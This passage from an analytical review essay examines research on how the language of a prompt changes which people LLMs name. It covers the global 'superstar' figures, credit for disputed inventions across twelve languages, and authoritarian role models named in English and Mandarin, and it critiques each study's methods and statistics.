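The question asked for one name, but answers contained 5.8 on average. Models evidently hedged by naming several candidates, and presumably often explained that opinions differ. Goethals and Rhue counted every name and ignored the order. A Bengali answer that named Tagore, then Shakespeare and Homer, would therefore count as identical to an English answer that named Shakespeare, then Homer and Tagore, though a user would probably notice the difference. Counting only the first person named, or the person the model finally chose, could reveal an effect of language that doesn't show in the published figures.

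The count also includes Hitler, who appears in 30% of the answers about political figures, presumably because someone can be "most influential" or "most famous" without being admired.

Answer length also varied by language, and differently for each model. Llama named 9.4 people per answer in English but only 1.4 in Arabic. Claude named 9.8 in English and 6.5 in Arabic, while GPT-4 was fairly steady, at between 4.2 and 5.8 in every language. That makes GPT-4 the best of the three for comparing languages, and its results do show a clear divide:

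| Prompt language | Different people named by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Portuguese, English, French, Spanish, Russian | 160–204 |
| Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | 333–419 |

GPT-4 named roughly twice as many different people in the Asian languages and Arabic as in the European ones, though its answers were about the same length. This seems to be evidence that language affects whom it names below the superstars. Some of the extra names may be translation mistakes, though, since converting a name from the Latin alphabet into Urdu script and back can easily turn it into someone else's. Script can't be the whole explanation, because Russian also uses a different alphabet and has only 204 names.

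The published top-ten lists contain several mistakes of this kind. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, appears in the list of computer scientists as two people, "Tim Berners" and "Lee". This alone adds about 0.4 to the average number of names per answer. The sixth most named artist is "Charles David", who is probably Michelangelo's statue of David or the French painter Jacques-Louis David. "Leon Harvey", seventh among medical researchers, is presumably William Harvey, who described the circulation of the blood. These errors remained after a manual check of the names, and there are probably many more among people whom models named once or twice. Such errors inflate the total of 2,412 but barely affect the rates for Turing or Newton.

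Other errors make languages look more alike than they are. Goethals and Rhue cite earlier research that found programs for picking out names work better on Western names than on Arabic ones. If the program missed local names in Arabic answers, the superstars would make up a larger share of the names it found there. Missed names might also partly explain why Arabic has the fewest names per answer.

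A larger doubt is that "Who is the greatest writer?" doesn't mention a country, so a worldwide answer is reasonable in any language. Someone asking in Urdu may want to know whom the world admires. Changing the adjective made little difference. Of the five used, "greatest" brought up the most different people (1,098) and "most famous" the fewest (886), but all five invite worldwide comparison. Goethals and Rhue propose, but didn't test, asking for answers relative to the culture or language, as Wang and colleagues had already done with ChatGPT.

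Short lists favour superstars, since a local poet who would come seventh never appears in a list of six, but much longer lists don't seem to solve the problem. Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, for the "Top 100" singers, bands, composers and other musicians. The lists were still mostly Western, with a strong lean towards the United States, and Asian and African musicians were almost absent. Spanish prompts produced slightly more musicians from Spain and South America, and Chinese prompts slightly more from China. Kruspe ran each request only three times and relied on the models to state where each musician came from, so these small shifts could easily be noise, but the general lean towards the West is too strong to be explained that way.

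The superstar effect can't be blamed on the models without a survey of people who speak each language, which Goethals and Rhue name as the main task for future research. It might well find Einstein far ahead among physicists in all ten languages, but it would be more surprising if most Bengali speakers put Shakespeare ahead of Tagore.

### Newer models

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether Newton still comes first in every language. Recent studies of other questions offer conflicting hints.

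Models still concentrate on a few people. In Żatuchin's 2026 study of estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers, the models could search the web, and the researcher checked their answers against a list of 939 real professionals. The models named only 26 of them, and three people received 45% of the mentions. These are local businesspeople who are not known worldwide, which suggests that a superstar effect doesn't require global fame. The sample is small, though, with only 128 mentions.

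The lean towards the West may be changing. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked newer models open questions about culture in several languages and found that the answers favoured Japan. But the researchers didn't ask for the greatest people, and a model that often mentions Japanese food or festivals may still answer "Shakespeare" when asked for the greatest writer.

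Guey and colleagues most directly challenge the idea of "one world, one opinion". They found in 2026 that models name lesser-known inventors far more often in the inventors' own languages. Goethals and Rhue's data could contain the same pattern, but it might not show in their published lists of the leading names for each profession, which combine all ten languages. A poet whom models named in every Urdu answer but in no other language would have a naming rate of 10%, too low for the top ten.

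## Disputed inventions, asked in twelve languages

A question about a disputed invention has only a few possible answers, and historians have documented them. "Who is the greatest physicist?" has so many that we learn little if a model omits a local hero. Guey and colleagues used 21 questions about disputed inventions and discoveries, including the radio, the telephone, the aeroplane, insulin, calculus and the discovery of HIV. One question, about magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), was a control because English is the associated language of all three main claimants.

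The researchers asked each question in Danish, German, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Swedish and Chinese. Each question had an open form, such as "Who invented the radio?", and a two-name form, such as "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?", with the names in both orders. In June 2026 they put the questions to five Chinese models, five American models and one from the French company Mistral, and got 75,896 usable answers. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were small and cheap, so the results may not apply to the developers' best models.

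Every pair of rivals needed its own two-name questions, so only about 18% of the answers are to open questions. This matters for nearly every figure below, because a two-name question supplies names the model might not have recalled by itself.

### Associated language, commemoration and power

Antonio Meucci worked on the telephone in the United States, but his associated language is Italian because Italy supports his claim. Jost Bürgi was Swiss and is John Napier's rival for the invention of logarithms, and his associated language is German.

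The researchers also counted how many of eight kinds of official honour each person's home nation has given them: a national day, a banknote or coin, a stamp, a statue, a museum exhibit, a place in the school curriculum, a named institution, and a government campaign for the claim. An honour counted only if it was for the disputed invention and had a solid source. Popov has all eight, including Russia's annual Radio Day. Newton has none, because Britain doesn't commemorate him specifically for calculus. Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to printing with movable type, also has none, because Korea instead honours the city of Cheongju and the *Jikji*, an early printed book.

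Finally, the researchers gave each person a power rank (low, comparable or high), which estimates how far that person dominates what the world has written about the dispute. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, ranks low because most accounts centre on Gutenberg. The researchers set the ranks without looking at the models' answers. But models learn from text, so it would be surprising if their answers didn't agree with ranks based on who dominates the text. The researchers counted the commemorations themselves, with no independent second count, though they have published a source for every honour.

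### Who gains in their own language

The table gives naming rates for twelve of the claimants, with open and two-name questions combined.

| Claimant | Dispute | Associated language | Honours (of 8) | Power | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 8 | Comparable | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | Chinese | 5 | Low | 98% | 79% |
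| Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 6 | Low | 81% | 66% |
| Reis | Telephone | German | 4 | Comparable | 65% | 51% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Printing | Korean | 0 | Low | 71% | 59% |
| Bürgi | Logarithms | German | 0 | Low | 98% | 88% |
| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 6 | Low | 89% | 83% |
| Scheele | Oxygen | Swedish | 5 | Low | 86% | 87% |
| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 3 | Low | 68% | 69% |
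| Marconi | Radio | Italian | 6 | Comparable | 100% | 98% |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 8 | High | 99% | 98% |
| Newton | Calculus | English | 0 | High | 100% | 100% |

Popov has the largest in-language advantage, at 37 points, followed by Bi Sheng with 19 and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont with 15. The average across all 55 entries is just under 5 points, and about half of the entries have an advantage of 2 points or less.

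Asking in a claimant's own language doesn't help some of those who most need it. Nicolae Paulescu, a Romanian physiologist, has a claim to the discovery of insulin, which most accounts credit to Frederick Banting, but models name Paulescu no more often in Romanian than in other languages. They also name Carl Wilhelm Scheele no more often in Swedish, although Sweden honours him in five of the eight ways. Both men are exceptions to Guey and colleagues' statement that less powerful claimants are "reliably remembered only by those who ask in their own" language.

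The published margins of error are also too narrow, because the method treats every answer as independent even though each model answered each question five times. They put Popov's advantage between 34 and 39 points and that of Giovanni Battista Grassi, an Italian claimant in the malaria dispute, between 1 and 10. With wider margins, Popov's advantage would still be clearly above zero, but Grassi's might not be. The full table also seems to contain an error. Thomas Edison has identical figures for the light bulb and for cinema, probably because the calculation merged his two disputes.

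### The odds ratio of 1.80

To combine all the claimants, Guey and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome here is whether an answer names a given person:

log(odds of being named) = a + b × M + terms for honours, power, answer length and question form

M is 1 if the prompt language is the person's associated language and 0 if not. The odds ratio for language, e^b, is 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). Asking in the associated language raises the odds of a mention by 80% and the probability by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

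The regression covers 49 people and 201,943 decisions about whether an answer named someone. The interval is still wide because the researchers allowed for similarity between answers about the same dispute, and there are only 20 disputes. This adjustment makes the interval more trustworthy than the margins for individual people, though with so few disputes it is probably somewhat too narrow. The odds ratio stayed between 1.48 and 1.93 when they left out one dispute at a time, and between 1.71 and 1.91 when they left out one model at a time, so the effect doesn't come from a single dispute or developer.

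In open questions alone, the odds ratio was 3.01 (2.00 to 4.55). The effect of language was larger in these questions, likely because a question that names both Popov and Marconi leads models to mention Popov in any language. Most people presumably just ask who invented the radio, so 3.01 better reflects what they would see, and the rates in the table probably understate the role of language for them.

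The evidence on commemoration is much weaker. Each extra honour multiplied the odds ratio for language by 1.11, but the interval runs from 1.01 to 1.22, so the true effect could be close to nothing. Among the nine people in the full table who have both a low power rank and a count of honours, the correlation between the number of honours and the in-language advantage in points is practically zero. Choe and Bürgi have no honours, yet each gains about ten points.

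Commemoration does seem to predict how often answers repeat a name offered in a two-name question. Answers usually repeat the name, and among people with a low power rank, they do so more often for those with more honours (a rank correlation of 0.80). Across everyone, the correlation with honours is only 0.25, compared with 0.47 for power. The 0.80 figure is based on roughly the same nine people, so one or two different scores could change it considerably.

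### How often models name only one inventor

Models usually acknowledged the dispute. In 60.5% of answers they treated the question of credit as open, and in another 34.9% they named a main inventor but mentioned a rival or said that accounts differ. The remaining 4.6% were cases of erasure, in which they presented one claimant as the undisputed inventor and named no rival.

The overall erasure rate of 4.6% is lower than most users would see. Most of the questions already included a rival's name, and erasure occurred in only 3.1% of answers to these two-name questions, compared with 11.2% of answers to open questions. A user who has never heard of Paulescu would have to ask an open question.

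Erasure was most common for insulin (23.6%), the liquid-fuel rocket (16.2%) and the aeroplane (10.0%), and never occurred for calculus. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because about a third of the insulin questions were open but only a seventh of the rocket questions were, so the rocket may well be the worse case. Even if models had erased the rivals in every open answer about the rocket, that would account for only 14.3% of the rocket answers, so in some of the others a model must have ignored a rival named in the question.

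Guey and colleagues suggest that erasure is common where a dominant English-language figure, such as Banting or the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard, has less powerful rivals. This fits the top three disputes but not the fourth, the periodic table (9.0%), in which the Russian Dmitri Mendeleev overshadows the German Lothar Meyer. It also fits the telephone badly, because Bell is as dominant as anyone in the study, yet erasure there was only 1.7%, perhaps because that dispute is itself famous.

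The published figures don't support their claim that someone who speaks only English gets the most Anglocentric account, with rivals least likely to appear, at least for erasure. The figures include how often the two judge models agreed in each language and the resulting kappa. If both judges found erasure about equally often, we can use those two numbers to calculate how common it was. Erasure occurred in about 3% of cases in English, among the lowest rates of the twelve languages, and about 8% in Hindi, the highest. An English speaker is therefore probably less likely than a Hindi speaker to be given only one name.

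Erasure rates varied widely between models. Grok 4.3 erased rivals in 11.5% of its answers and Qwen3.6 Plus in 10.3%, compared with 0.7% for GLM-5.1. The researchers attribute part of this difference to some models writing less, but Qwen's answers were among the longest. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat gave some of the shortest answers and erased rivals in only 3.2% of them, so developers can evidently build models that mention rivals without writing at length.

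### Could something other than language explain the advantage?

**Answer length.** Longer answers name more people, so the advantage could arise because answers are longer in certain languages. The regression allows for length, and answers in a person's associated language were slightly shorter on average than the rest (666 tokens against 714). But token counts are an imperfect measure of how much an answer contains. English needs fewer tokens than most languages and is the associated language of about 40% of the claimants, so the in-language answers would be shorter in tokens even if they contained just as much. The counts probably also include hidden reasoning, since ByteDance's model averaged 1,520 tokens under a limit of 1,500. Length is still unlikely to explain a gap of 37 points, but it could account for some of the small gaps.

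Judges might overlook a Russian or Chinese name written in another script. For people whose associated language uses the Latin alphabet, the odds ratio was 1.49 (1.32 to 1.69), lower than the 2.20 for everyone else but still clearly above 1. Using the second judge's decisions instead of the first's gave an odds ratio of 1.67 (1.27 to 2.20), and the two judges' estimates for individual claimants correlated at 0.95.

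People whom models name in almost every answer, such as Newton, can make a regression unstable. Without them, the odds ratio was 1.88 (1.31 to 2.69).

**The MRI control.** The three MRI claimants all worked in English-speaking countries, so a question in English shouldn't favor one over the others, and any advantage they share can't come from national rivalry between languages. Guey and colleagues report "little or no language effect" for the control, but all three do slightly better in English, Raymond Damadian and Peter Mansfield by 4 points each and Paul Lauterbur by 2. English answers seem to mention a few more people overall. This could explain most of the advantage of the less famous English-language claimants, such as William Henry Fox Talbot in photography (5 points) or John Logie Baird in television (4 points). The control doesn't test whether answers in Russian or Portuguese also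 name more people than usual. One could check this for Russian by seeing whether its answers also mention the radio's Brazilian and Indian claimants, Roberto Landell de Moura and Jagadish Chandra Bose.

Wikipedia article size accounts for only about an eighth of the language effect, measured on the regression's logarithmic scale. The researchers used it as a rough test of the simplest explanation, which would be that more text about Popov exists in Russian than in other languages. When they added the size of each person's article in all twelve languages to the regression, the odds ratio for language fell from 1.59 to 1.50. Article size had no clear effect of its own (1.15, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.37).

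This result rules out less than it seems to. The researchers measured articles in bytes, and a Russian letter normally takes two bytes and a Hindi letter three, while most English letters take one. Distortions like this tend to hide a real effect. The length of the article about Popov may also matter less than how often Russian texts about radio mention him, because models recall a name from an achievement less reliably than an achievement from a name. Those texts include Wikipedia's article about radio, but also schoolbooks and news reports, which Wikipedia can't represent. The researchers conclude only that the size of a person's encyclopedia entry doesn't explain the advantage.

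### Asking in Russian or answering in Russian

The inventor study can't separate the effect of asking in Russian from that of answering in Russian, and Guey and colleagues call separating them "the single most informative next experiment". Nobody seems to have done this for inventors, but two studies from late 2026 did it for other questions, with different results.

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, asked eight models about Nigeria's official statistics in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then repeated the questions but requested the answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in every language. This is weak evidence that the language of the answer hardly matters for disputed inventions, because no model got more than 31% of the Nigerian questions right in any language. A model that hasn't learned Nigeria's fertility rate can't give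 it in English either, whereas models have clearly learned about Popov.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) combined six question languages with six answer languages. One of its three tests is closer to the case of inventors, with questions on the history, geography, culture and celebrities of places where a particular language is spoken. Ten small open models were right 60.8% of the time when the question and answer were both in that language, 55.4% when only the answer was, and 54.9% when only the question was. They scored 48.5% when neither was in that language and the two were in different languages. The language of the question and the language of the answer therefore seem to matter about equally. The two effects may not be fully separated, because in a sample that people checked, only 61%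 of the answers were in the language requested.

If the same holds for inventors, models asked in Russian and answering in English would name Popov more often than in an all-English exchange but less often than in an all-Russian one. This is a guess, because getting a fact right is a different task from choosing which claimants to mention.

### Other limits

Guey and colleagues say the most important next step is for humans to check the judges' decisions. When Yeom and colleagues did such a check, human reviewers accepted 38% of a sample of multiple-choice answers, while the judge model had marked 66% as correct. Relying on the judge would have reduced the measured accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8. With short free-text answers, the judge underestimated accuracy by 14 points in Hindi but was right on average in English and Korean. Deciding whether a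 text contains the name "Popov" is far easier than deciding whether an answer is correct, so errors in the inventor study are probably much smaller.

The choice of disputes also limits the results. Bi Sheng is the only Chinese claimant, and Korean, Hindi and Romanian have one claimant each. Nine of the twelve languages are European, and most of the inventions come from Western science and technology of the last two or three centuries, so the results are of little use to Arabic or Swahili speakers.

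There were too few Chinese claimants to test whether Chinese models favour Chinese inventors, but the developer's country may well matter. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of political questions about the United States and China, found that the developer's country and the language of the question had effects of about the same size. Every model, including the American ones, leaned more towards China when asked in Mandarin.

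### Is this nationalism?

Guey and colleagues offer one possible interpretation of their results as a computer-made form of "banal nationalism", Michael Billig's term for the small daily reminders of the nation that people hardly notice, such as a flag that nobody waves. In this view, a model that names Popov when asked in Russian can remind people of the nation, as a monument or schoolbook does. They don't suggest that models have loyalties. They say the results may simply reflect which names and inventions appear together in each language's texts.

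The experiment shows only that asking in certain languages makes models mention certain people more often. No question stated where the user was, and each claimant has only one associated language, so the experiment can't separate the effect of nationality from that of language. In the researchers' own example of a classroom in Lisbon, pupils may hear about Santos-Dumont, but he was Brazilian, so the model isn't giving them their own national hero. Similarly, a question in German brings up the Swiss Bürgi for users in Berlin. The evidence of nationalism would be stronger if models named Santos-Dumont more often to a Portuguese speaker in São Paulo than to one in Lisbon.

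Reference works credited different inventors in different countries long before chatbots existed. The Independent's *How many people does it take to invent the lightbulb?* reported that Microsoft's CD-ROM encyclopedia Encarta credited the light bulb to Edison in its American edition and to Joseph Swan in its British one. Both editions credited the telephone to Bell, while the Italian edition credited it to Meucci. Accounts of who discovered HIV also differed. A Microsoft manager explained that 65 people in London had put the British edition together "from a British perspective".

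On those three subjects, models are less partisan than Encarta was. They name Swan in at least 98% of answers whether or not the question is in English, and they name both main claimants to the discovery of HIV just as consistently. They name Meucci in 83% of answers in languages other than Italian. A large part of the reason may be that Encarta had a separate team for each country, while a single model is trained on all the languages together. Models do leave Popov out of some answers in Danish, but no editor chose that omission for Danish readers.

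### Famous names everywhere, lesser-known names in some languages

Goethals and Rhue found a superstar effect, with the same few people dominating in all ten of their languages. The results here are compatible with theirs because the two studies mostly concern different people. Models name Newton, Bell and the Wright brothers in nearly every answer, just as they name Turing whenever someone asks for the greatest computer scientist. Language matters most for people like Popov and Santos-Dumont, whom models have learned a lot about but don't always name.

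Part of this pattern follows from how odds convert to percentages. Suppose that asking in the right language multiplies everyone's odds of a mention by 1.8. Someone whom models name in 99% of answers elsewhere would rise to 99.4%, someone at 50% would rise to 64%, and someone at 5% would rise to only about 9%. The same multiplier would therefore barely change how often models name the most famous people, make a large difference for lesser-known figures, and leave obscure ones obscure. There is also some evidence that the multiplier itself is smaller for famous people. A high power rank multiplied the odds ratio by 0.76, but the interval of 0.59 to 0.98 only just excludes no difference.

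How many people fall into the middle group depends on the model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% for the least popular subjects to 39% for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed between 6% and 8% throughout. If a model can recall little about anyone, changing the language can bring out few lesser-known names.

Goethals and Rhue's top-ten lists combine all their languages, which can hide differences between languages. For example, Popov's naming rate across all twelve languages is about 51%, which doesn't show that Russian speakers hear of him far more often than others do.

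A disputed invention has so few claimants that a small rise in probability can bring one of them into the answer, whereas a local poet competes with hundreds of others. It is unclear from the inventor study whether the advantage might be much smaller for poets because of this competition, or larger because literature is so closely tied to language.

Changing the language usually adds a name instead of replacing one. Popov appears in 85% of the Russian answers, but few of them can leave out Marconi, who appears in 98% of answers in languages other than Italian. Someone asking in Russian will usually read about both men, while someone asking in another language has a roughly even chance of reading about Popov. The naming rate doesn't measure the order of the names or how much credit each person gets, so it is unknown how often the Russian answers present Popov as the inventor and Marconi as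 the rival.

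## Role models for 222 nationalities, asked in English and Mandarin

Unlike the questions about inventors, every question Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked included a nationality, and they varied the language as well. They got the idea when one of them, Rada Mihalcea, was surprised to see ChatGPT name Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist dictator until 1989, as a Romanian role model. In *Testing the Authoritarian Bias of LLMs*, an online summary of the study, the researchers write that this made them wonder what political leanings might appear in answers to questions that aren't about politics.

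In May 2025 the researchers asked eight models about 222 nationalities. The paper gives the question as "Who is a {nationality} role model?", but the prompt in its appendix reads "Who are some {nationality} role models?" They also requested a short justification and, if possible, at least two or three names of "actual, recognizable individuals". Judging by the published counts, most models gave three or four names per nationality, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about eight in English and six in Mandarin. The word "recognizable" probably favours politicians a little, because far more people would recognize a president than an admirable teacher.

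### Who counts as authoritarian

The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first received only a name and determined whether the person was mainly known as a political figure, a category that included monarchs, diplomats and major activists. If so, it estimated when the person was politically active. It then received ratings for those years from the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that sorts countries into four types, from closed autocracy to liberal democracy. It picked the matching country and that country's most common type during the period, then labelled the person democratic or authoritarian.

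If a person had served in a government, the judge had to label that government. A government counted as authoritarian if it held no multiparty elections, if its elections weren't free and fair, or if it severely violated any of five conditions, such as free expression or the right of most adults to vote. For an opponent or activist, the judge considered only the person's philosophy.

For anyone who held office, the label describes the political system more than the person. Julius Nyerere led Tanganyika to independence, ruled Tanzania as a one-party state and stepped down voluntarily in 1985. Many Tanzanians revere him, but under these rules he gets the same label as Syria's Bashar al-Assad. Taken literally, the rule about voting would also label Abraham Lincoln authoritarian, because most American adults couldn't vote in the 1860s. The researchers acknowledge that some figures don't fit a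 two-way label but don't report how many.

Two volunteers, from Italy and Hungary, checked 100 of Gemini's labels. Each found four mistakes, only one of which was the same, and one volunteer thought that six more people couldn't be clearly classified. Gemini had given no label to another two. Up to 15 of the 100 labels were therefore doubtful. That is a lot when the languages differ by only six points, although errors that affect both languages equally would cancel out.

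Three other judge models relabelled a tenth of the names. They classified 33–38% of the politicians as authoritarian, close to Gemini's 37%. The share of names classified as politicians varied much more, from 43% for DeepSeek to 61% for Llama. The volunteers couldn't check who counted as a politician because they saw only people whom Gemini had already classified as political.

### More politicians in Mandarin

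| Model | Politicians among all names, English | Mandarin | Authoritarian share of politicians, English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 42.8% | 33.7% | 45.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.7% | 41.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.2% | 42.0% | 35.2% | 41.4% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 37.0% | 42.3% | 35.0% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.6% | 50.9% | 32.6% | 43.4% |
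| Qwen3-235B | 40.4% | 49.7% | 34.6% | 40.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 47.7% | 48.8% | 42.9% | 37.7% |
| Average | 38.0% | 45.3% | 35.9% | 42.0% |

All eight models named more politicians in Mandarin, and in seven of them a larger share of those politicians was authoritarian. Combining the columns shows what changed in an average set of 100 names:

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Not politicians | 62 | 55 |
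| Democratic politicians | 23 | 23 |
| Authoritarian politicians | 14 | 19 |
| Politicians with neither label | 1 | 3 |

The number of democratic politicians was the same in both languages, so on balance the extra authoritarian figures in Mandarin replaced athletes, writers, scientists and other people outside politics. Naming more politicians in Mandarin, with the same mix as in English, would still have produced about half of the rise from 14 to 19. Saying that models name more politicians in Mandarin therefore describes the result at least as well as saying that they lean towards authoritarians.

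Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral, is better described as showing no change between English and Mandarin. Its authoritarian share fell from 42.9% to 37.7%, but about 18% of the politicians it named in Mandarin have neither label, compared with under 5% in English, perhaps because a small model makes more mistakes when it writes foreign names in Chinese characters. Among the politicians with a label, the authoritarian share rose slightly, from 44.9% to 46.2%.

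Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between English and Mandarin in five of the eight models, all but Grok, Qwen and Ministral. Their test treats every name as independent, although several names come from the same answer and both languages cover the same nationalities. A better test would have compared the English and Mandarin answers for each nationality. Still, a shift in the same direction in seven of the eight models is unlikely to be due to chance.

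The individual examples are much weaker evidence. GPT-4o named Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan, Claude named Fidel Castro, Gemini named Assad, Grok named Alberto Fujimori of Peru and Qwen named Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua. The online summary also lists Libya's Muammar Gaddafi. Each model answered only once per nationality and language, so we don't know how often Claude would name Castro. The prompt also required a justification, but the published results cover only the names, so an answer that called Castro deeply controversial would count the same as one that praised him.

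### A role model or just an important person

"Role model" normally means someone whose conduct is worth copying. The researchers suspect that models often respond as if it meant someone historically important. To test this, they tried five wordings with three models and 20 countries. In one, they added a definition of a positive role model that stressed good conduct, and in another, they asked for famous people instead. The table gives the share of politicians whom the judge labelled authoritarian.

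| Model and language | Role model | With definition | Inspirational | Exemplar | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, English | 33.3% | 18.8% | 47.1% | 56.2% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, Mandarin | 62.5% | 35.3% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, English | 30.8% | 26.7% | 25.0% | 42.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Mandarin | 63.6% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, English | 33.3% | 31.2% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 44.4% |
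| GPT-4o, Mandarin | 42.9% | 30.8% | 56.2% | 47.1% | 55.0% |

The definition lowered the share in five of the six rows and raised it slightly in the sixth, Llama in Mandarin. The share fell by about half for DeepSeek but hardly at all for GPT-4o in English. With the definition, GPT-4o's answers no longer differed between the languages, while Llama's differed by 40 points. So the ambiguity of "role model" explains some, but not all, of the authoritarian names.

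In English, "role model" produced a much lower authoritarian share than "famous" did, so the choice of term affected the models' answers. For DeepSeek, the gap was 36 points in English but only 8 in Mandarin, and the two languages gave almost the same result for "famous". The Mandarin wording of "role model" may have been closer to "famous person" than the English wording was. Llama fits this explanation less well, because its share for "famous" was also 22 points higher in Mandarin.

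The Mandarin word used for "role model" could greatly affect the answers, but the appendices print only the English prompts. Mandarin has several options, including *bǎngyàng*, an example to follow, and *mófàn*, which appears in official titles such as "model worker" and might bring up people whom a state has honoured. The native speakers who reviewed the translation would probably have caught an outright mistake, but the Mandarin term may still imply admiration less strongly than the English one.

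These percentages are also rough. Twenty countries with three or four names each, about two-fifths of them politicians, would give around 30 politicians per cell, so one person more or less changes the result by about three points. The countries also aren't a random sample, since the first eight on the list are the countries of the eight authoritarian figures the paper gives as examples, one for each model. The experiment is good evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect.

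### Countries with few famous democrats

For countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2% of the political role models were authoritarian. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this to mean that models reflect the prevailing political system. That seems right, though the labelling rules make a high figure almost inevitable. Uzbekistan, for example, has never had a president who came to power in a free and fair election, so any Uzbek head of state a model names will be labelled authoritarian. To name a democratic politician, the model would have to pick an opponent of the government or an activist, and few of them are well known abroad.

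It is hard to tell whether 67.2% is high or low without a reference population, such as each country's most-read political biographies on Wikipedia, labelled by the same judge. The overall figures of 35.9% and 42.0% have the same problem, because many of the 222 nationalities belong to countries with a long history of authoritarian rule.

Even if a country has few famous democrats, a model doesn't have to name an autocrat. The question wasn't limited to politicians, so a model could name Alisher Navoi, the fifteenth-century poet whom Uzbeks regard as the founder of their literature. For countries like Uzbekistan, the share of authoritarian politicians among all the names would be more informative than their share among politicians, but the paper doesn't report it by country. Assad is also a poor answer to a request for a Syrian role model, no matter how few democratic politicians Syria has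 had.

### Approval of current leaders

In a separate test, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked the same models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries. Most came from opinion surveys, such as whether the leader is honest or handles the economy well. The models chose from four answers, scored from 1 to 4, which the researchers converted to a scale from −1 (least favourable) to +1 (most favourable):

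score = (answer − 2.5) ÷ 1.5

A leader's average over all the questions is the FavScore. The researchers then compared democratic and authoritarian leaders, using V-Dem's rating of each country.

Averaged over the eight models, authoritarian leaders scored −0.07 in English and 0.10 in Mandarin, while democratic leaders scored 0.11 and 0.21. All eight models rated democratic leaders higher in both languages. The rise for authoritarian leaders is about a quarter of the distance between "disapprove" and "approve". Scores for democratic leaders also rose, so part of the shift is a general tendency to answer more favourably in Mandarin. Grok refused 68.5% of the Mandarin questions and Claude refused about a third in each language, but leaving both models out barely changes these averages.

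The two-way label is a problem here too. V-Dem rates Ukraine and India as electoral autocracies, so Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Narendra Modi count as authoritarian leaders. In English, four of the models gave Zelenskyy one of their five highest scores, presumably because of his role in the war rather than a liking for autocracy. DeepSeek ranked China's Xi Jinping first in both languages.

The models also rated their agreement with the 30 statements of the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes. All eight agreed more in Mandarin than in English. Agreeing with any of the statements counts as authoritarian, so a model that was more inclined to agree with any statement in Mandarin would also score higher. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) call the F-scale "contested" and object that the questions about leaders and role models capture associations with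 political figures, not authoritarian behaviour. In their own English-only tests of 17 models, agreement with authoritarian statements was common in questionnaires but much rarer when the models wrote realistic political texts, so a model that names Castro as a role model won't necessarily write in favour of one-party rule.

Newer models still assess some leaders differently depending on the language of the question. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that answers in Chinese are kinder to China's leaders and institutions. The project's *Model Audit* has since put 828 political questions to nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A panel of judge models compared each model's answers to the Chinese and English versions of a question, with both answers in the same language, and chose the more favourable one. For every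 model, the judges chose the answer to the Chinese question more often when the subject was China. The gap was fairly small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 59% of comparisons, because its English answers about China were already very favourable.

### Which effects the design can separate

Every role-model question was asked in both languages, so the design can isolate the effect of switching from English to Mandarin for the same nationality. As in the inventor study, this switch usually changes the language of the answer too, and it may also change the exact meaning of "role model". The paper compares only totals, not individual names.

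The design can't isolate the effect of naming a nationality, because every question names one. Comparing the lists for Libya and Sweden doesn't help, since they have to differ. Adding any nationality probably makes models name more politicians, because a president represents a country in a way that a chemist does not, but checking this would require asking "Who are some role models?" in both languages.

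The results also cannot show whether models favour a country's own heroes when asked in that country's language, as they favour Popov in Russian. Mandarin is the main language of only a few of the 222 nationalities, so almost all the Mandarin questions are about people who mainly speak another language. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports a separate audit that asked GPT-5.5 about politics in 38 countries, both in English and in a language spoken mainly in that country. The less open a country's media, the more often the answers in its own language favoured those in power. Models' moral judgements of political figures also vary across the six official languages of the United Nations. Neither finding shows whom models would name as role models if a Libyan asked in Arabic or a Romanian asked in Romanian.

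## Scholars recommended to users in different countries

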